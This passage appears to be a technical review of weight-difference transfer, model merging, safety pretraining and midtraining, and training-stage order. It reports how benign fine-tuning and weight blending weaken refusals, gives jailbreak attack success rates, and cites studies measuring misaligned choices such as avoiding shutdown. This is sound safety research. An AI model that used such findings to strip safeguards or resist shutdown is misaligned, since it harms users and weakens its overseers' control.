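A developer who has already tuned one version of a model can use the method to avoid repeating the work on a newer version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 instruct model on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish instruction data, and added each weight change to the Llama 3.1 instruct model. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish. It fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3 model.

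Cao and colleagues propose predicting such a model's score on a benchmark by adding the gain that post-training gave the old base model to the new base model's score. They report that this explains more than 99% of the variation in actual scores, but benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that almost any sensible prediction would correlate strongly with the actual scores. For the 8B model on IFEval, the formula gives $32.3+(66.2-40.0)=58.5$, but the model scored 72.3.

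### Training an adapter on the base model

If the domain data is a set of worked examples rather than raw text, a developer can train a LoRA adapter on the base model and then attach it to the instruct model. Wu and colleagues introduced this method, Shadow-FT, in 2025. It uses the same arithmetic as the chat vector, but adds a small task update instead of the update from a long training run on raw text.

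GIFT, the method of Ruan and colleagues, brings in the instruct model earlier. Before training, the instruct model reads each example response and assigns a probability $q_t$ to every token $y_t$. The adapter then trains on the base model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t} q_t \log p_{\text{base}+\text{adapter}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the base model's loss is 3.0 on a token to which the instruct model gives a probability of 0.05, and 0.5 on a token to which it gives 0.9. In ordinary fine-tuning, the first token counts six times as much as the second. GIFT multiplies each loss by the instruct model's probability, giving 0.15 and 0.45, so the second token counts three times as much as the first. This weighting is meant to avoid changes that clash with the instruct model when the adapter is attached.

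Ruan and colleagues tuned models on 2,000 mathematics examples, and tuned one of them on 10,000 medical exam questions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three medical tests.

| Model and subject | Instruct (%) | Direct fine-tuning (%) | Shadow-FT (%) | GIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
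| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Fine-tuning the instruct models directly made all of them worse and roughly halved the mathematics scores of three. Shadow-FT avoided most of the damage but still made Qwen2.5 worse at all six sizes tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. GIFT improved every model, and IFEval scores changed little, from 73.8 to 74.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.2 to 72.1 for Qwen2.5 7B.

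The comparison may make direct fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ruan and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0002, for every method, and at that rate about eight updates halved an instruct model's accuracy. A lower rate might have preserved much more of it.

GIFT may also be weak at teaching facts that are new to the instruct model. The instruct model assigns low probability to the tokens in such facts, and the adapter learns least from those tokens. The medical results show that this is not an obstacle for exam questions in a well-covered field, but a company's internal procedures or a little-known language could be harder to teach.

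### When addition fails

Adding the weight changes from post-training and domain training to the base model produces a model that no training run has tested. A toy model whose output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1, shows what can go wrong. Post-training doubles the first weight and domain training doubles the second, so each alone raises the output from 1 to 2. If the effects simply added up, the combined model would output 3, but it outputs $2\times2=4$. With changes of 1% instead of 100%, the output is 1.0201 instead of the expected 1.02, and the error hardly matters. Addition is therefore safest when both changes are small.

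Large weight changes can still be combined if the models lie in a connected region of weight space. Two low-loss models $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are linearly connected if every blend $(1-\alpha)\theta_a+\alpha\theta_b$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, also has low loss.

Lin and colleagues studied the effect of distance using five checkpoints of the Olmo 2 7B base model, three from pretraining and two from midtraining. They fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting weight difference to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the checkpoint from the end of midtraining.

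| Source of the added difference | After addition (%) | After further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| Early pretraining | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Middle of pretraining | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| End of pretraining | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Middle of midtraining | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning a nearby checkpoint worked better than fine-tuning the model itself. Adding one from a distant checkpoint destroyed most of the model's ability, although all of the differences came from the same training data. Differences from the two midtraining checkpoints did not improve the earlier model from the end of pretraining, which scored 24.4% without them and 22.6% and 24.0% with them. Lin and colleagues conclude that addition works best within a linearly connected region, and that the receiving model must be capable enough to use the difference.

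As the last column shows, fine-tuning after the merge repaired even the worst combinations. The repaired models ended up slightly better than the one that started without an added difference.

These results matter for domain training because midtraining is continued training on selected data. A long enough domain run might also change a base model too much for the published difference to work, and nobody has established the limit. Model size may also matter. When Jindal and colleagues swapped differences between the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, average scores rose by only 0.5 and 0.1 points. They attribute this to the models' small size, but the two Qwen versions may also differ more than Llama 3 and 3.1 do.

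In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict whether a weight change learned on a base model will transfer to its post-trained versions. They made smaller models by removing about half the layers from a base model and training the remaining layers to imitate the original. They then added the weight change from that training to post-trained versions that had been cut down in the same way. To see how well the transferred change fitted, they also trained the cut-down post-trained models directly and measured the cosine similarity between the two weight changes.

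| Post-trained model | Cosine with the base model's weight change |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.30 |

The weight changes were nearly equal in length, so the cosines show how much of the borrowed change points in the right direction. At a cosine of 0.73, the useful component is 0.73 of its length and the perpendicular component is 0.68. At 0.30, the perpendicular component is 0.95. Transfer was reliable for the models with the highest cosines, less reliable for the Think models, and least reliable for Llama.

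Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't provide a simple test for domain tuning. The figures compare two training runs and don't directly measure the difference between an instruct model and its base. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest cosine, yet it is one of the models for which other researchers got good results by adding weight differences. Computing the cosine also requires training the post-trained model as well as the base, which the method is supposed to avoid. The cosine could still be useful in a short pilot run.

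### Merging clinical models

Medicine provides the most realistic tests, because researchers there have trained on billions of tokens. Lyu and colleagues began with GatorTronLlama, a version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on 282 billion tokens of medical papers, guidelines and anonymised hospital notes. They blended it with the Llama 3.1 8B instruct model instead of adding the full weight difference. The simplest blend is

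$$W = (1-\alpha)W_{\text{clinical}}+\alpha W_{\text{instruct}}$$

which is the same as

$$W = W_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)(W_{\text{clinical}}-W_{\text{base}})+\alpha(W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Blending therefore scales down both changes, while addition keeps them in full. For the weight that was 0.20, 0.28 and 0.23 in the earlier example, an equal blend gives 0.255 and addition gives 0.31. Lyu and colleagues also used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights so that the blend keeps a similar overall length. SLERP's blending parameter is $t$.

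| Model | Medical knowledge (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 68.96 | 22.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.45 | 52.53 |
| SLERP blend, $t=0.7$ | 69.69 | 51.66 |

The blend recovered almost all of the instruct model's ability to follow instructions, and its medical knowledge score reached 70.39% at $t=0.4$. The gains are small, and some may be luck, since Lyu and colleagues searched over many blends and chose the best settings on the same benchmarks used to measure the gains. It is also unclear how much the domain training itself helped, because after 282 billion tokens the clinical model scored only half a point higher on medical knowledge than an ordinary instruct model.

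The benefit was clearer in clinical writing. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and writing notes from conversations with patients. The SLERP blend scored highest on all five. On radiology summaries, it needed 64 examples to match GatorTronLlama's performance with 256. The blending method made a surprising difference, as the best linear blend scored lower on every task than a version of GatorTronLlama tuned on medical instructions.

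Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, started from instruct models instead. They trained three of them on about 5 billion words of German medical text, then used SLERP to blend each with its original version. Because each model was trained from the same version it was blended with, the blending mostly shrinks the domain update. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical benchmarks.

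| Model | Original instruct (%) | After medical text (%) | After blending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Both 7B models learned a good deal from the text, and on average they kept all of it after blending. The further gains from blending are within the margin of error. Doll and colleagues report that blending restored at least part of the lost instruction following, but the models also mixed languages and wrote longer answers. They did not train the matching base models, so we can't tell from this study which starting point is better for German medicine.

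A follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), shows that a developer could easily stop such training too early. The researchers put eight Qwen instruct models through the same process and tested 18 checkpoints of each. A judge model's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but more detailed scores support it. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept improving until the end, so partway through training a model can sound more expert than it is.

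### Do refusals transfer too?

In all of the following studies, the transfer of safety is an assumption. The *Intern-S1* comparison of starting points did not measure refusals, and neither did the main evaluations of instruction residuals, ParamΔ, transfer between versions, GIFT or layer-pruned models. The GIFT experiments tested Shadow-FT only on mathematics, medicine and general abilities. The clinical studies did not test safety either. Lyu and colleagues leave clinical safety to future work. The first German study tested knowledge, answer quality and faults such as language mixing, and the follow-up scored answers on five of the six qualities in an existing rubric, omitting safety.

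The weight difference between the instruct and base models contains everything that post-training changed, including whatever makes the model refuse. If adding that difference to a tuned base model carries over instruction following, it is reasonable to think refusals might carry over too. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals in a model that still answers normal requests well, so a high IFEval score is not evidence of safety.

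The combined model could lose refusals even if the two weight changes combined perfectly. Suppose again that a model refuses when a prompt's refusal score is above 0.5. The base model gives some harmful request a score of 0.30 and post-training adds 0.30, so the instruct model scores it 0.60 and refuses. Domain training on medical text, which discusses poisons and overdoses matter-of-factly, might lower the score by 0.15. The combined model would then score the request 0.45 and answer it.

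Blending can also weaken refusals because, like partial adaptation, it scales down the post-training change. In a linear blend at $\alpha=0.4$, the same request's score would gain only 0.12 from post-training and lose 0.09 to domain training, ending at 0.33, barely above the base model's. Lyu and colleagues found their best medical score at a similar setting, so a developer who chooses a blend by its medical knowledge alone could pick one that has lost many of its refusals.

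## Does safety last longer when it is trained in earlier?

Safety seems to last longer when developers start training for it before post-training, but most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and some of the tests were mild. Further tuning can weaken the refusals that post-training adds, and developers hope that safety learned in pretraining or midtraining will be harder to remove. Few people who tune open-weight models can repeat pretraining, but many could run a midtraining phase of a few hundred million tokens.

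### Rewriting the pretraining text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety into the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web documents for risk from 0 to 5 with both a Qwen model and a small classifier, and kept the higher score. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject is sensitive. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

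The researchers turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They also rewrote these dialogues as articles about the ethics of each case, which they call moral education data. They inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at 5% of positions throughout unsafe text. Safe text never contains the tag, so the model learns to predict it where harmful content is likely.

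A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions as the model writes. It keeps several partial responses at once and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. If the probabilities for four partial responses are 0.30, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most natural continuations, and chooses between the others in the usual way.

Every model then went through the same post-training, which included refusal examples, and was finally fine-tuned on GSM8K's maths problems. The table shows unsafe rates after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

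| Pretraining data | Unsafe rate after GSM8K tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| Moral education added | 20.0 |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8 |

All the models had low unsafe rates before the maths tuning. Maini and colleagues call these rates near zero, but they also say that tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which implies that it started at about 10%.

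The last row probably combines two effects, because the tags are mainly useful with SafeBeam, which changes how the model picks its words. When the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the rate after GSM8K was about 30%. This suggests that the tags work better when introduced in pretraining, but that model had standard pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text and the refusals.

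Fine-tuning on GSM8K usually does little damage to a chat model's safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that GSM8K did substantial damage in only one model, Olmo 2 13B, while Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. The ordinary model in *Safety Pretraining* lost much of its safety after tuning on GSM8K, so its post-training may have been unusually fragile. Tuning on Alpaca would have been a harder and more realistic test.

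### Why the safest text produced a less safe model

Training only on documents with a score of 0 raised the final unsafe rate by 5 points. Maini and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. The gap could be chance, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in base models. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The two studies share researchers, data and a model design, so the second is not an independent check.

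Harmless text can also teach facts that a model can put to harmful use. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this by training 135-million-parameter models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. Harmful requests asked which drug would cause a given injury. One training set left out every sentence that answered such a request but kept ordinary warnings about side effects, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". The model trained on this set refused direct harmful requests after post-training, but its attack success rate was 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning, apparently because it had learned to reverse the warnings.

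Rewriting the dangerous sentences to stress the danger did worse, at 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The best method added a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after each passage of training text and taught the model to stop after an "Unsafe" label. Its rate was 2.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The method also worked outside the invented world, reducing unsafe answers after benign fine-tuning in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of real text.

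### When should the safety data start?

Sam and colleagues varied when the data from *Safety Pretraining* entered a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens. They trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models only on safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, then on the full safety mix. They trained a fourth model, labelled 100%, only on safe text. They then gave all four models the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, and one pass through GSM8K.

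| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K tuning | about 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak prompts | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best starting point depends on the decoding method because the two methods rely on different things the model has learned. Ordinary sampling here picks from the ten most probable next tokens, so safety depends on what the model tends to write. SafeBeam depends on how accurately the model predicts the harmfulness tag, and starting at 0% gives the model the most training on that prediction. In support of this, a simple classifier applied to the models' activations separated safe from harmful text best when the tags were present from the beginning. The jailbreak results fit this explanation less well,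 because SafeBeam did better there with a later start.

The reason ordinary sampling favours a delay is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data introduced too early competes with learning basic language and facts and leaves the model with shallow rules, but they did not test this. A later start also means less safety data, since a model that starts at 60% has only 240 billion training tokens left. The amount cannot be the whole explanation, because the safest model was often one with an intermediate start. The repeated measurements appear to come from sampling the same models again, not from new pretraining runs, so a small difference between 20% and 60% may not be reliable.

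There is no need to delay safety data to protect capability. Training with it from the start gave an average of 37.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for training on safe text alone. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%, perhaps because the rewritten documents keep facts that filtering removes.

### Reading about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to change how AI is portrayed in the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down, and behaves well. For others, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

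The researchers then described similar situations to the models and counted how often the models chose the worse of two actions. This misalignment rate differs from an unsafe rate because nobody is asking for harmful help. Post-training used SFT and DPO data from Olmo 3, including its safety examples.

| Change to the training text | Base model, misaligned (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
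| None | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, extra phase after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 |

The documents about well-behaved AI cut the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the gap between these two models shrank from 35.5 to 21.7 points but remained large. An extra phase of 1 billion tokens at the end, half synthetic documents and half replay, worked almost as well as adding documents throughout.

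The ordinary base model's starting rate of 45% is close to the 50% that guessing between two actions would give, so the model may have had little tendency either way. The documents also covered the same situations as the questions in the table, with about 2,800 documents for each. Memorisation cannot explain the whole effect, since the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers wrote no documents. But general fiction about kind AI companions had much less effect, so the text may need to be close to the situations in the test.

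Tice and colleagues also tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally did not change, even in models trained without the added documents. Because there was no loss of alignment for alignment pretraining to prevent, this test is little evidence about its durability. The added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, and they lowered average capability by 2 to 4 points.

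### A larger model with reasoning training

*Alignment Pretraining* did not include reinforcement learning in its post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) did, using a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 340 million tokens of the same documents about well-behaved AI, and another on 340 million tokens of those about badly behaved AI. A third version skipped this phase. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

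On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps between them. On chat tests that were less like the documents, the models trained on either kind of document were similarly aligned, and at least as aligned as the model trained on neither. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

If stories about bad AI help as much as stories about good AI, the model is probably not just imitating the behaviour in them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment more familiar to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more easily from later training. The table from Tice and colleagues also hints at this, because the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the ordinary model.

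### Midtraining on the model's own explanations

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with existing base models, mainly Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their data totalled about 200 million tokens and came from 185,000 prompts, about a quarter of them unsafe.

For each prompt, the base model receives a safety label and a reference answer and writes a document with fixed headings for the task, the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences, the best way to respond and how to check the facts. It then writes a reasoning trace and an answer based on the document. If a user tries to obtain someone's login details, the model describes the harm to privacy in the document and directs the answer towards legitimate account recovery. It uses the same headings for mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model filters out poor examples,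 and the base model trains on the rest with the next-token loss.

This reduced the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks from 30.4% to 8.4% for the smallest model, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4B model, and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the largest. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 examples, either half safety or all general. For comparison, they also midtrained models on data from the two earlier pretraining projects.

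| Midtraining before SFT | 1.7B: mixed / general | 4B: mixed / general | 8B: mixed / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 / 26.3 | 10.8 / 13.6 | 12.6 / 11.6 |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 12.4 / 37.1 | 7.7 / 17.3 | 5.0 / 15.9 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 12.3 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 14.5 | 4.6 / 18.0 |
| Safety midtraining | 8.9 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

The older datasets made models safer when SFT also contained safety examples, but without those examples the models were less safe than ones with no midtraining. The new method held up much better, and even after general SFT the 4B model's rate rose only from 6.6% to 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues report reductions of 70% to 75% compared with SFT alone, but their baseline is models tuned on reasoning traces from Claude. Compared with the models in the first row, which were tuned on their own traces, the reduction is 44% to 57%.

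General SFT was also an easy test for this method because its reasoning traces follow the same pattern of goals, knowledge and consequences as the midtraining data. They give the model more practice at what it has just learned, which Alpaca's short, direct answers would not do. But reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of that training lowered the ordinary 4B model's safety by 13.2 points and the midtrained model's by only 1.4.

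Zhao and colleagues credit the lower attack success rate to the training stage itself. The 4B base model's rate was 22.8% when they used the reasoning traces for SFT and 7.5% when they used the same traces for midtraining. But both runs started from the same base model and used the same examples, so the difference must come from the training settings. For example, midtraining counted the prompt tokens in the loss, which SFT normally does not. Midtraining also did some of what SFT usually does, since it included answers in a chat template and raised the 4B model's average score on general benchmarks from 47.6 to 73.1.

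### What a model reads last

Two models can look equally safe after SFT and still lose different amounts of safety later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early Olmo 2 1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on general preference data.

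After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. DPO then lowered these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 points. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers also lowered refusal rates, by 16.9 points for the web-text model and 6.1 for the safety-text model, although both learned the task equally well.

In another comparison, models were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the models that got the safety text last and 36 points in those that got it first. This is compatible with the timing study by Sam and colleagues, because their safety data continued to the end of pretraining regardless of when it began.

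The safety-text model kept more refusals, but this did not clearly make it less harmful. A classifier's harm scores for the responses differed at most weakly between the two models. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and its average capability was 0.9 points lower.

The protection was also smaller in checkpoints with more pretraining. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. One reason may be that the 4-trillion-token model kept most of its refusals anyway. But shrinking the safety text to 5 million tokens at the early checkpoint also removed nearly all the protection, so the safety text's share of total tokens seems to matter. At 4 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 40 billion tokens.

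### Adding safety to a finished base model

Developers starting from a published base model may still benefit from a short midtraining phase, since Zhao and colleagues changed Qwen3 substantially with only 200 million tokens. Their data taught the model directly how to respond to harmful requests. The safety text used by Lu and colleagues barely changed refusals after SFT and affected only how well they survived. A short midtraining phase may therefore need example responses to harmful requests as well as text about safety.

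Training cost is not the main obstacle. Tice and colleagues estimate that training each of their models from scratch cost about $35,000. Their extra phase of 1 billion tokens is less than 0.2% of the total, so at the same rate it would cost under $100, plus the cost of writing the documents.

Early safety data can also make later alignment training more efficient. Anthropic midtrained models on 41 million tokens of documents based on a model specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on 1,250 to 80,000 alignment examples. At every fine-tuning dataset size, the combination reduced misaligned behaviour in agentic tests more than fine-tuning alone. However, the comparison did not test how well these effects survive tuning for a new domain.

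A midtrained base model still needs post-training. Someone who cannot repeat the developer's post-training could try adding the difference between the developer's published post-trained and base weights to the midtrained model. A midtraining phase of 200 million tokens might change the weights little enough for this to work, but these studies did not test it. They also did not test whether refusals would survive safety midtraining, complete post-training and then tuning on a specialist instruction dataset. The closest test, by Tice and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions and code and did not measure refusals.

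## Should capability and safety be trained in separate stages?

Separate stages are easier to run and test, but a later stage can undo earlier training, so keeping some safety data in every supervised stage is the safer default. How much is undone depends on the later stage's data and length, and on how much the stages' goals conflict. In one experiment with agents, most of the safety gain survived a later round of helpfulness training.

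### The practical arguments

Supervised examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks need different losses, and a developer who trains on them in separate stages can test each checkpoint and rerun only the stage that failed. Separate stages also keep slow tasks from holding up the rest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one joint round of reinforcement learning for most tasks and a separate one for software engineering, where attempts take much longer to generate. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) calls joint reinforcement learning impractical for agents because every task's environment and reward model must run in parallel, but NVIDIA's joint round shows that a large developer can manage it.

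Choosing the order of the stages can also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains on human preferences before mathematics and code because preference training makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a limited response length. But *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that no single order is best for every model.

The main argument for joint training is that later stages partly overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a base model on four kinds of task in turn and tested it on all four after each stage.

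| Latest training stage | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | Online retail | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online retail | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The retail stage erased nearly all the gains in mathematics and search. Training on instruction following then restored some of each, so the model had not lost those abilities completely. Wang and colleagues tested only one order and included no safety stage, so refusals might behave differently. In a milder example that does involve safety, Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3's unsafe rate rose again at DPO.

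Training one skill at a time can also encourage a model to exploit that skill's reward. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a language model that got worse at skills the current stage did not reward. So its developers trained instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every reinforcement learning stage, and added safety in the later ones.

### A model with two weights

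A toy model shows what a second stage can cost. Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, with a capability loss $f$ and a safety loss $g$:

$$f=(x-1)^2+10(y-1)^2,\qquad g=10x^2+y^2$$

Capability depends mostly on $y$ and safety mostly on $x$, so a good compromise exists near $(0,1)$. Capability training ends at $f$'s minimum, $(1,1)$, where $f=0$ and $g=11$. The gradient of $g$ there is $(20,2)$, so one safety step of size 0.05 moves the weights to $(0,\,0.9)$, where $f=1.10$ and $g=0.81$.

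Joint training can do slightly better. Minimising $f+1.42g$ leads to about $(0.066,\,0.876)$, where $g$ is again 0.81 but $f$ is only 1.03. The difference is small because the safety stage stopped after one well-sized step. If it continued to the minimum of $g$ at $(0,0)$, $f$ would rise to 11, whereas minimising $f+g$ gives 0.91 for both losses. In this example, running the safety stage for too long raises $f$ far more than splitting training into two stages does.

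### Why alternating closes the gap

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved a version of this result for DPO and SFT. They measure how far a model is from the best compromise between the two losses:

$$G_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\left[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta')+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\right]$$

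The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference data counts. For some datasets, $G_\lambda$ stays above a fixed positive value however long the two stages run. The second stage minimizes only its own loss, so extra steps move the model towards that loss's optimum rather than the compromise.

The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the order when someone fine-tunes an aligned model. Fernando and colleagues argue that the usual order, SFT followed by DPO, also causes forgetting. DPO's pull towards its reference model doesn't fully prevent this, because DPO and SFT use different training prompts.

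Their first remedy, ALRIGHT, randomly chooses one loss before each update, taking a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the combined loss, but each step computes only one of the two losses. After $T$ steps, the gap is at most proportional to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. This expression is 0.46 at 100 steps, 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.01 at a million, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

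The second method, MAXRIGHT, chooses each update based on how much each loss can still improve. It subtracts from each loss the best value that loss can reach when trained alone, multiplies the remainders by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and updates the model on the loss with the larger result. If the remainders are 0.4 for DPO and 0.1 for SFT and the weights are equal, the next update uses DPO. To save computation, MAXRIGHT can compare the losses only every few steps, but waiting 1,000 steps between comparisons made a small model swing back and forth between the two goals.

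Fernando and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3 8B on general instructions and human preference data. The table gives results with preference weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For sequential training, they instead split the training time between the two stages in the same proportions. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
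|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Combined loss | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

Joint training raised win rates by 19 to 31 points. The alternating methods did about as well as the combined loss, which took up to 58% longer to run than sequential training. The effect on knowledge is less clear. Fernando and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat the others on MMLU, but each of these methods scored below sequential training at one of the three settings.

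This is good evidence for mixing SFT and DPO updates, but only indirect evidence about safety, because the experiment measured win rate, which reflects general preference, and did not measure how many answers were harmful. The proof also assumes a simplified model in which only the output layer changes, and it shows that bad datasets exist but not how common they are.

### Agents trained in both orders

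*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested the training order directly and found much less forgetting. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. For example, one asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a drug without saying how much. A safe agent checks the records or asks instead of guessing.

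Plaut used DPO to train LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Judge models scored each attempt at a task from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Some runs trained for only safety or only helpfulness, some for one and then the other, in either order, and some for both at once. Half the tasks were for training and the other half for testing.

If $S$ is a model's safety score after a given kind of training, the persistence of safety is

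$$P_S=\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

A value of 1 means helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means it removed the whole safety gain. If the three scores in the formula were 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be $0.8/1.0=0.8$.

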